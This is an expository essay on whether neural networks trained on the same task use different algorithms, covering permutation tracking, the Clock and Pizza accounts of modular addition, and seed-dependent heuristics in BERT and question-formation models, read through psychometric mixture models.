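The sequential procedure applies one more permutation at each layer, as a person would at each step. The parallel procedure uses a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects, by keeping two running counts, but for five objects the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

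The associative algorithm works because permutations can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same, so abcd equals (ab)(cd). In the first layer, each position combines its own permutation with the one before it. In the next layer, it combines this pair with the pair before, and so on. With eight permutations, the last position reaches the answer in three layers.

| Layers completed | Permutations combined at the last position | Position the restored prefix must reach |
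|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The number of permutations covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Each layer also doubles the length of the prefix that researchers must restore and the share of states that a probe can read.

In the parity-associative algorithm, a few early layers find the parity by counting all the odd permutations at once. To determine which of the 60 orders with that parity is correct, the model uses the same doubling procedure as in the associative algorithm. A probe should therefore be able to read parity from an early layer onwards at every sequence length, long before it can read the state.

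Patching should give two different results for this algorithm. If the original and corrupted sequences end in states with the same parity, the pattern should look associative. If the parities differ, the last position takes in the wrong parity in the first few layers, and restoring earlier positions after that can't correct it. The model should then combine the wrong parity with the right remaining information and produce a particular kind of wrong answer.

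| Procedure | Prefix that must be restored | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | Improves by equal steps | Equal steps, or no improvement |
| Parallel | The whole sequence after a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer | Doubles, or no improvement |
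| Parity-associative | Doubles if parities match, otherwise the whole sequence after a few layers | Doubles with each layer | Perfect from an early layer |

### What the models did

For each version of the task, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, including some with more than 700 million parameters. They started some of these models from pretrained weights and others from scratch, and used up to 12 different orderings of the data.

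The patching results formed two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and one matching the parity-associative algorithm. The probes split the models into the same two groups. When the researchers restored intermediate prefixes in parity-associative models, the models gave answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. This is strong evidence that these models use the parity they compute early on.

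Li and colleagues also found attention heads in the early layers of parity-associative models that attended mainly to odd permutations. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest scores were 90% with three objects and 84% with five. In associative models, no head scored above 6%.

They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel procedures. The probes' accuracy on the state rose roughly exponentially through the layers, whereas it would have risen in equal steps under the sequential procedure and jumped to perfect under the parallel one. Pythia-160M also has only 12 layers, so at one permutation per layer it could not have handled sequences of 100. Transformers can work sequentially if they write down each state before moving to the next. He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*,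 2026) trained small transformers to do this on the even permutations of five objects, and the models solved sequences of every length up to 128. Models that had to answer without writing anything down failed once the sequence was too long for their number of layers.

Li and colleagues say their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms. Their account is weakest on how parity-associative models combine the information that parity leaves out, a step they deliberately describe vaguely. With three objects, the internal representations of the six states form a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one end and the three odd orders at the other. The pairing of even orders with the odd orders opposite them varies from run to run, so grouping these models by encoding would split the class.

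### How often each procedure appears

GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

Zhang and Li trained models with the Pythia-160M architecture from scratch on permutations of three objects. After 10,000 training steps, seven of eight runs could track parity much further than they could track the state. In a smaller set of runs, only one of three did. With five objects and much smaller models, they used the same 36 pairings of starting values and data order at each of three depths. Of the 36 models at each depth, 33 learned parity first with four layers, 28 with eight and 31 with twelve. None became associative at any depth. Li and colleagues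 did find associative models with five objects, so the mix of classes depends heavily on how researchers train the models.

Li and colleagues could also steer models towards one procedure. In one experiment, they first trained models to predict the next word in artificial documents whose words were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic made certain permutations more likely. Models that started from scratch and received this initial training always learned the associative procedure. Training on documents of random permutations had no such effect.

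By contrast, training models to report only the parity before they learned the full task produced parity-associative models, even from pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to be associative. Training on gradually longer sequences had no obvious effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two became associative and three parity-associative.

To count the models in these experiments, Li and colleagues classified them by their answers after 10,000 training steps instead of patching or probing each one. They used a pattern in the answers that they had already matched to the internal evidence. Psychometricians use diagnostic items in a similar way, except that Li and colleagues knew the two classes beforehand and had examined the internals of models in both.

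### What the wrong answers contain

The pattern appears on long sequences. Both kinds of model answer almost perfectly up to a certain length, usually close to their training length, and then accuracy drops steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98% for the state and for its parity. The two lengths coincided in associative models, but in parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate over longer sequences than the state did. Associative models generally stayed accurate over longer sequences than parity-associative models and learned faster.

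At lengths between its two cutoffs, a parity-associative model that gets the state wrong still tends to get the parity right. Suppose it gives the right state for half of the sequences of some length and the right parity for 98%. Out of 100 answers, 50 have the wrong state, and only two of those have the wrong parity, so 96% of the errors (48 of 50) have the right parity.

For an associative model, the matching cutoffs suggest that its errors are unrelated to parity. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the 119 incorrect orders, 59 of which have the right parity, about half would have the right parity by chance. Its parity accuracy would then fall below 98% when its state accuracy fell below about 96%. Since accuracy drops steeply, the two cutoffs would be close together.

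The same difference appears during training. Models that end up parity-associative first learn parity over all 100 positions and then learn the states, while associative models improve on both together. A psychometrician who tested a population of these models halfway through training would find many wrong answers with the right parity.

### What right-or-wrong scoring loses

Take two models that both give the right state for half of the long sequences, one with each algorithm. With the error rates above, their answers to an item would have these probabilities:

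| Answer | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, with the right parity | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Wrong, with the wrong parity | 0.25 | 0.02 |

If the analyst scores the answers only as right or wrong, the two columns are identical, so latent class analysis could not separate the models even with a million such items. If the analyst records the parity of wrong answers, each error with the right parity nearly doubles the odds that the model is parity-associative, and each error with the wrong parity divides them by about 12.6. Ten errors with the right parity would raise even odds to about 740 to 1.

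In a real population, right-or-wrong scores give some information about which procedure a model uses, because the associative kind stays accurate on longer sequences than the other kind does. But longer sequences are harder for both kinds, so the items keep the same order of difficulty, and a mixture Rasch model would probably put both kinds in a single class and estimate higher ability for the associative models.

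The loss is also severe for models that fail almost completely. On five objects, a model that computes only the parity and picks the rest at random is right one time in 60, and one that picks entirely at random is right one time in 120. Both kinds seem to occur among Zhang and Li's 36 runs at each depth, which differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Most of these runs learned parity first, and the rest made no progress.

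If a model tracks parity, right-or-wrong scoring would take about 1,400 items on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it does. Checking the parity of each answer takes only seven items, because each answer with the right parity doubles the odds. Right-or-wrong scoring needs more items as the number of possible answers grows. With three objects, it would need only about 56, because the success rates with and without parity tracking are 1/3 and 1/6.

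Psychometricians have models that keep the wrong answers. Bolt, Cohen and Wollack (2001), in *A Mixture Item Response Model for Multiple-Choice Data*, extended a model by Darrell Bock in which every option has its own probability. In their version, the latent classes differ in how strongly they lean towards each option. The probability that person i in class c chooses option v on item j is

P(v | θ_i, c) = exp(λ_jv θ_i + ζ_jvc) / Σ_w exp(λ_jw θ_i + ζ_jwc)

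Here θ_i is the person's ability, λ_jv describes how the appeal of an option changes with ability, and ζ_jvc is the option's basic appeal to members of class c. If all 120 orders were options, the analyst would have to estimate 119 values of ζ for each item in each class, far too many for most data sets. Grouping the answers into the three rows of the table above reduces the number to two.

Letting classes differ in this way matters because a single ability scale would be misleading here. *Same Test, Better Scores* uses wrong options to measure intelligence more precisely, on the grounds that an option that satisfies two of three rules is better than one that satisfies none. On permutations, the same reasoning would give credit for wrong answers with the correct parity, which would raise the scores of the parity-associative models, even though these generally do less well on long sequences.

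Ordinary language models with similar total scores can make different patterns of errors. *Close enough?* (2026) tested small models on multiplication and checked whether their wrong digits had the same parity, odd or even, as the correct digits. This is different from the parity of a permutation, but the scoring problem is the same. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% of the products right, and 93% of its wrong tens digits had the correct parity, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right, 61%, but only 69% of its wrong tens digits had the correct parity, a difference that ranking the models by accuracy would not reveal.

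### Finding the categories without knowing them

Grouping wrong answers by parity only works if the analyst already suspects that parity matters. Zhang and Li developed a method that works without this suspicion. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that a model gave to each possible answer. They then grouped the correct answers whose averages were nearly the same, since the model evidently did not distinguish them. They applied this method to 41 saved copies of transformers trained on nine tasks of the same mathematical form. In 38 copies, they found exactly the groups that the theory predicts for a model that ignores order. For permutations of a row, these groups are the two parities. The other three copies distinguished all the answers.

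Other kinds of network can make errors that parity does not capture. Zhang and Li also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. During training on five objects, one of these networks first learned the position of a single object, reaching an accuracy of about 1/24. It then learned the positions of a second and a third, and its accuracy rose to about 1/6 and then 1/2 before it solved the task. It never went through a stage where it tracked only parity, so sorting its wrong answers by parity would not have revealed what it had learned.

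Zhang and Li then checked some of these stages inside the networks. In six recurrent networks trained on the even permutations of five objects, the errors suggested that each network tracked the positions of two objects and guessed the other three. The researchers copied a few components of each network's memory from a run on one sequence into a run on another. Over the next 50 steps, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the answers placed the two objects as if the network had read the first sequence. The information inferred from the errors therefore matched information the networks stored and used. The evidence is weaker for networks trained on all 120 permutations, because only one of five networks in a preregistered attempt met the selection rule. Copying that network's whole memory changed its answers as predicted in every case.

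A model whose errors have the right parity is not necessarily using the parity-associative algorithm. The small transformers that Zhang and Li trained on five objects also tracked parity, with up to 99.99% accuracy, but after the first few permutations they guessed among the 60 orders with that parity. One of them was still guessing this way after five million training steps on a version with four objects. On long sequences, such a model would be in the same class as a parity-associative model past its state cutoff. Sequences of intermediate length would distinguish the two, because the parity-associative model can still solve them.

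Researchers could use steering to test a mixture model directly. They could train some models on the topic documents and others on parity, confirm each model's procedure by patching, and choose test lengths at which the two groups are equally accurate. They could then check whether the model of Bolt and colleagues, given only the answers, assigns each network to the right class. The patching would have to come first because Li and colleagues sorted the steered models by their answers, and a test that relied on that sorting would compare two classifications that were both based on answers.

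The two classes might also be specific to this task. Li and colleagues looked for four procedures chosen in advance, in fairly small models trained specifically on permutations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* studied language models that followed objects through changes described in ordinary sentences. These models retrieved the relevant information and combined it at the last word, once the question was clear, rather than building up the state step by step across layers or words.

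## Modular addition and the dispute over how many algorithms there are

In the permutation models, patching and probes sorted the same networks into the same two groups. For modular addition, researchers disagree about how many algorithms the networks use. In 2023, one team reported two different algorithms in networks trained on this task. Another team later re-examined two of those networks and concluded that both run the same algorithm. A mixture model fitted to the answers could not resolve this disagreement, because the networks answer every item correctly.

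### Clock arithmetic on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the hours wrap round at 12. Most of the networks in this dispute use a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58. They receive two numbers, a and b, and give each of the 59 possible answers a score called a logit. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. Each pair (a, b) is one item, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 items.

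Many trained networks represent the numbers as points on a circle:

a → (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), where θ_a = 2πfa/n

Here n is the number of hours and f, the frequency, is a whole number. With f = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. With f = 17 and n = 59, each number is 17/59 of a turn from the next. Numbers that differ by 7 are then neighbours on the circle, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

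### The Clock and the Pizza

The Clock procedure adds the two angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues described it in 2023 in small transformers. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

The result is the point at the angle 2πf(a + b)/n. The network compares this point with the point for each possible answer c, which gives

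Clock logit for c = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

This is highest when c is the correct answer. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a procedure that needs no multiplication. It adds the two points instead of their angles:

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

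This sum lies either at half the required angle or directly opposite. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 give a point at 15°, and 7 and 6 give one at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, so both pairs get the answer 1. The points for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

The network still has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, can easily compute absolute values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by listing the outputs for all inputs, and goes on to explain how the units do it. The logits are

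Pizza logit for c = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor comes from the length of the sum. Points on opposite sides of the circle cancel out when added. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 4 land on the centre, and so do 9 and 3, even though the answers are 2 and 12. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but with f = 1 the factor drops from 1 for equal numbers to 0.027 for numbers 29 apart. A network can compensate by using more circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

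### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues began with two small transformers. They fixed the attention in one so that it added up the information from both positions, and left the attention in the other trainable. They then removed all but one circle from the representation of the numbers. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the items right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With a single circle left, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

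To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues used two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the representation of a affects a logit in the same way as a small change to that of b. It is 1 for the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two, and lower for the Clock, which multiplies them. The other metric, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer:

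distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread over all pairs)

The spread is the standard deviation. Distance irrelevance is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. The fixed-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the network with ordinary attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

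Zhong and colleagues trained many more transformers, varying the attention continuously from fixed to fully trainable. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy had clearly circular representations, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Most of the circular networks qualified as either Clock or Pizza. Zhong and colleagues give no overall share for each, and one would mean little because the mix depended on the settings. The Pizza dominated when the attention was mostly fixed and the Clock when it was mostly trainable, and wider networks switched to the Clock only at higher levels of trainable attention. With a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza even with fully trainable attention, after several tries.

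### One algorithm for all the networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This works because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor other than 1.

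The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but several circles together can narrow down the answer in much the same way. If the correct answer is 10, its neighbours are 3 and 17 on the circle with frequency 17, 30 and 49 on the circle with frequency 3, and 6 and 14 on the circle with frequency 15. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and only 10 is at the centre of all three groups.

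They also prove that a network needs only a few circles to pick out the correct answer. If it sums cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over m random frequencies, the number of frequencies it needs to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 to give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer with a probability of at least 0.9, where the highest possible logit is 5. The sum in this proof has no factor for a − b, so it leaves out the feature Zhong and colleagues used to recognise the Pizza.

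The experiments covered transformers with fixed and trainable attention and also multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, all with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input had the form

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most strongly. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. In most training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted curves without lowering accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed terms that depend on a + b. With n = 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups.

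McCracken and colleagues allow that the Clock and the Pizza could differ in detail. They compare the two to programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently.

### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They consider all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency together. If both phases of each neuron are equal, its input becomes

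cos φ × (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ × (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

Every neuron in the group then receives a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza's sum. Plotted in two dimensions, the 3,481 inputs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group needs four quantities, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These give one point on each of two circles, and such pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points in each pair turns the torus into the disc.

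Their theorem shows that simple neurons almost surely produce one of these two shapes, provided that φ_L and φ_R follow the same distribution. This condition is plausible because a + b equals b + a. The Clock would put the inputs on a circle according to θ_a + θ_b. No combination of simple neurons' inputs can do that, because these inputs contain no products of a term in a and a term in b. The theorem thus excludes the Clock by assuming simple neurons, so the argument depends on whether real neurons are simple.

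Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Pizza and one Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted one frequency group from each. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each group, and both plots showed a disc. The neurons in both networks responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. In an MLP that received a and b side by side instead of added together, four dimensions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as they would for a torus.

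They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, according to their appendix, though the main text gives 703 as the total. They recorded which inputs activated each neuron most and compared the resulting distributions with a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.034, and each of them differed from the side-by-side MLP by 0.17 to 0.20. In another 100 runs for each kind and depth, they counted the holes in the shapes that the inputs formed at each layer. In both kinds of transformer, these shapes were mostly discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

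### What still supports two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by how its logits depend on a − b, and explicitly not by its circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look mainly at the shape in the first layer. Two networks can share that shape and still differ in their logits, so the disc does not refute the original observation. The single-circle test is the hardest part of that observation to explain away. Inputs on a disc are at different distances from the centre, depending on a − b. The effect of this on accuracy could average out across many circles but not with only one, yet the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b when it had one circle left.

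Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also mention that some first-layer neurons in transformers with trainable attention contain a term that depends on a + b, which means that attention multiplies to some extent. Gradient symmetricity reflects this. Its distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table but describe as small in their text. For distance irrelevance, the gap was 0.21. Neither metric separated the two kinds of transformer in every case.

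Their large experiment compares architectures, whereas Zhong and colleagues sorted individual networks and had already found a Pizza network with trainable attention. So far, the direct evidence comes from one network that both metrics clearly label as Clock. A better test would select several hundred such networks and check their first layers.

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have responded to either reply. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also co-wrote *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which appeared before both replies. It cites the Pizza as evidence of a large range of solutions for the "low-level details of algorithms", which is close to McCracken's view. Later authors have not settled on one account. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still describes trained networks as split between two qualitatively different algorithms, while *The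 Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both the split and the proposed unification.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) applied distance irrelevance to MLPs trained in many different ways. In the main comparison, every run scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none was a Pizza. However, these networks received the two numbers side by side, the arrangement that produces a torus, so high values are expected on either account. Sager and colleagues also found that the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the other. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence for the Clock unless the Pizza formula fits clearly worse.

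### A gradual transition between the two

A simplified network shows how both patterns of logits could come from one mechanism. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study networks that add the two representations before the neurons receive them, so the two phases of each neuron are equal. For their theory, they let the neurons square their input instead of using ReLU. The same simplification also works when the phases differ. Squaring a simple neuron's input produces the term

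2 cos(θ_a + φ_L) cos(θ_b + φ_R) = cos(θ_a + θ_b + φ_L + φ_R) + cos(θ_a − θ_b + φ_L − φ_R)

This contains the sum of the angles that the Clock needs, although the neuron received only a sum of separate terms. Suppose that each neuron most strongly supports the answers that match φ_L + φ_R, and that these phases are evenly spread over many neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports such an alignment in trained networks. Let r be the average of cos(φ_L − φ_R), with differences in either direction equally common. Adding up the neurons' contributions then gives a logit proportional to

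[1 + r cos(2πf(a − b)/n)] × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

If the phases are independent, r is 0 and this is the Clock formula. If they are equal, r is 1 and the expression in square brackets becomes 2 cos²(πf(a − b)/n), twice the square of the Pizza's extra factor. Values of r between 0 and 1 give every degree of dependence on a − b between these two cases.

So a network can produce the Clock's logits without multiplying anything in its attention. This also means Clock and Pizza could be two ends of a continuum, as Rule I and Rule II were in the simplified balance-scale network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that transformers with trainable attention spread over a wide range of both metrics, and they attribute this partly to how far the phases differ. But real ReLU networks are more complicated than this model, which does not explain why a network with a disc in its first layer would pass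 the single-circle test.

### Perfect answers contain no classes

Zhong and colleagues discarded every network that did not reach perfect accuracy on the validation items. When all networks answer all 3,481 items correctly, no item distinguishes one network from another. A mixture model can fit the data perfectly with a single class whose chance of success is 1 on every item, and any further class would only add parameters. Recording the content of wrong answers, which worked for the permutation models, does not help because there are no wrong answers.

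The two formulas still differ in their graded outputs, such as the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer. Zhong's Pizza network relied mainly on three circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Frequency 44 gives the same circle as frequency 15, but in the opposite direction. The table shows the margins from both formulas if all three circles count equally, and the margins for another set of frequencies.

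| Procedure and frequencies | a = b | 13 apart | 26 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either set | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Pizza, 3, 15 and 17 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Pizza, 6, 25 and 29 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

All items are equally easy for the Clock, whereas some are harder than others for the Pizza. A mixture model for graded responses could use this difference, but it might not recover the classes that Zhong and colleagues distinguished. The harder pairs differ between the two Pizza networks in the table, so the model could split the Pizza networks by frequency. With 29 circles, there are 3,654 possible sets of three. Distance irrelevance avoids this problem because it measures how much a − b matters, regardless of which differences are hard. A psychometrician could calculate it from the logits alone, without examining the network's internals.

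The overall size of a network's margins does not show which algorithm it uses. In Sager and colleagues' networks, the average margin was 5.02 with one training method and 0.54 with another, although both kinds of network got at least 97% of the test items right and, according to the researchers' checks, used the same algorithm. An analyst would have to rescale the margins within each network before comparing their patterns.

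### Which differences count

How many strategies there are depends on how closely one looks:

| What the networks must share | Groups among the networks in this dispute |
|---|---|
| The answers | One |
| The overall plan of combining several circles | One, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape formed by the first layer's inputs | Two, disc and torus, with both kinds of transformer mostly in the disc group |
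| The effect of a − b on the logits | Clock and Pizza, with intermediate cases |
| The frequencies | Potentially thousands |

The disagreement is partly about which row of this table to call the "algorithm". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as versions of one solution, because the disc is a projection of the torus. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, which summarizes their argument, reports that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms later. At that level, "Clock" and "Pizza" describe stages of one computation. By contrast, the claim that trainable attention multiplies the coordinates concerns a particular step in a particular network, so researchers can test it by intervening on the attention, whichever row they call the algorithm.

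For a psychometrician, a strategy class should help predict which items a test-taker will find hard. The approximate Chinese Remainder account explains why a few circles are enough, but it does not predict which pairs a network will get wrong if it loses some of its circles. The Pizza formula does, once the frequencies are known. Predicting such failures requires separating networks by their dependence on a − b, even if they all follow the same plan, but someone who wants to know whether an explanation of one network carries over to the next may reasonably put them in the same class. The number of neurons involved matters for neither purpose. Sager and colleagues raised the effective number in the first layer from 154 to 254 out of 256 by changing the training method, and the network still added in the same way.

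## Identical models that learn different language rules from different random seeds

The modular-addition networks answered every item correctly, so their answers could not be used to sort them into strategy classes. In language tasks, researchers can avoid this problem by using diagnostic items unlike the training sentences. Several teams have done this with models that share an architecture and training examples and differ only in their random seeds. These models are much like test-takers with identical schooling, so any difference in their strategies comes from chance. They usually get nearly the same score on ordinary items.

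### A hundred models with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which picks the answer.

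On an ordinary test of 9,815 sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. An analyst who saw only these answers would have little reason to suspect that the copies used different strategies.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of diagnostic items for three heuristics.

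| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies every complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept" |

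HANS also includes pairs on which each heuristic gives the right answer, which makes six categories. The copies scored fairly consistently on five of them. On the sixth, the pairs where lexical overlap fails, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would score 50%. The range was wider, from 0% to 66%, on items that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The test has 1,000 of these swap items, so luck on individual items cannot explain this range.

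A wide range of scores does not show that there are two classes, since the copies could lie anywhere along a continuum.

### Straight paths between weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among the same 100 models without using their diagnostic answers. They compared the models' weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts. If θ_A and θ_B are the complete sets of weights of two models, then

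θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

gives a new set of weights for every α between 0 and 1. These sets lie on a straight path from one model to the other, and each of them is a network that can take the test. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss, a graded measure of error, along the path. If it stays low, the two models lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

They call their measure of this barrier the convexity gap. It is the largest rise in loss on any stretch of the path, measured against a straight line between the losses at the ends of that stretch. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.45, and the loss along the path falls to 0.40 a quarter of the way across, rises to 0.44 in the middle and falls to 0.40 again at three quarters. There is no barrier compared with the two ends of the path, but the loss rises by 0.04 between the two low points.

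Juneja and colleagues calculated this gap for pairs of models, using only the loss on ordinary sentence pairs, and treated it as the distance between them. A clustering method then sorted the models into two groups. The larger group tended to do better on items where lexical overlap fails, and the smaller group on items where the constituent heuristic fails. Juneja and colleagues call the larger group syntax-aware, because the constituent heuristic requires a model to recognise clauses and phrases. They call the smaller group syntax-unaware, because lexical overlap needs only an unordered set of words.

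A mixture item response model separates classes by this kind of change in relative difficulty, and here the grouping is based on something other than the answers.

Group membership only partly predicted the diagnostic scores. A model's relative distance from the centres of the two groups correlated with its lexical-overlap score much better than the sharpness of its loss (how steeply the loss rises around the model's weights) did. But membership explained only some of the long tail in the lexical-overlap scores, and it poorly predicted reliance on the subsequence heuristic. The long tail is a reason for caution about classes inferred from these scores alone, because skewed scores produced a doubtful second class among Sen's Korean pupils.

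Juneja and colleagues note in a footnote that diagnostic performance varies continuously with group membership. Models in the better-generalising group that lie near the boundary behave a little more like models in the other group. The team saw something similar when training models on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the boundary could drift into the larger group late in training, while models near the centre of either group moved further in. The groups therefore seem real, but a simple label doesn't show how firmly a model belongs to its group.

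A barrier shows that mixing the weights of two networks works badly, but it doesn't show what circuits either network contains or what they compute. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order would give identical answers, yet the average of their weights might be useless. That is less likely for these models, which all started from the same pretrained BERT. A barrier on the straight path between two networks also doesn't rule out a gradual transition, because curved paths of low loss generally connect trained networks.

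### Two rules for forming a question

Sentence inference has many possible heuristics, and a model can use several of them at once. Question formation is simpler, because researchers can build the training data so that two known rules both fit it perfectly. The model reads a statement and turns it into a yes-or-no question:

"My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

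A model learning to turn statements into questions could learn the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or the hierarchical rule of English grammar, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question when the main clause's auxiliary comes first. They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

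Sentences of the second kind are an out-of-distribution test, because the model never has to turn one into a question during training. The linear rule scores 0% on them and the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch on this task, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. In half of the examples, the model only had to copy a statement. These statements could include sentences like the second one without showing the model how to turn them into questions. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the copying examples contained no such sentences, but most did when all the copying examples were of this kind.

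With mixed data, the outcome depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as the average change in its diagnostic score between consecutive tests. A 300,000-step run has 150 tests. If its score climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the average change is less than one percentage point. If its score alternates between 20% and 80% from test to test, the average change is 60 points.

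Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mix of data. Other runs kept swinging until training stopped, even though their ordinary scores stayed steady. A psychometrician who tested one of these unstable runs twice, a few thousand steps apart, might put it in a different class each time.

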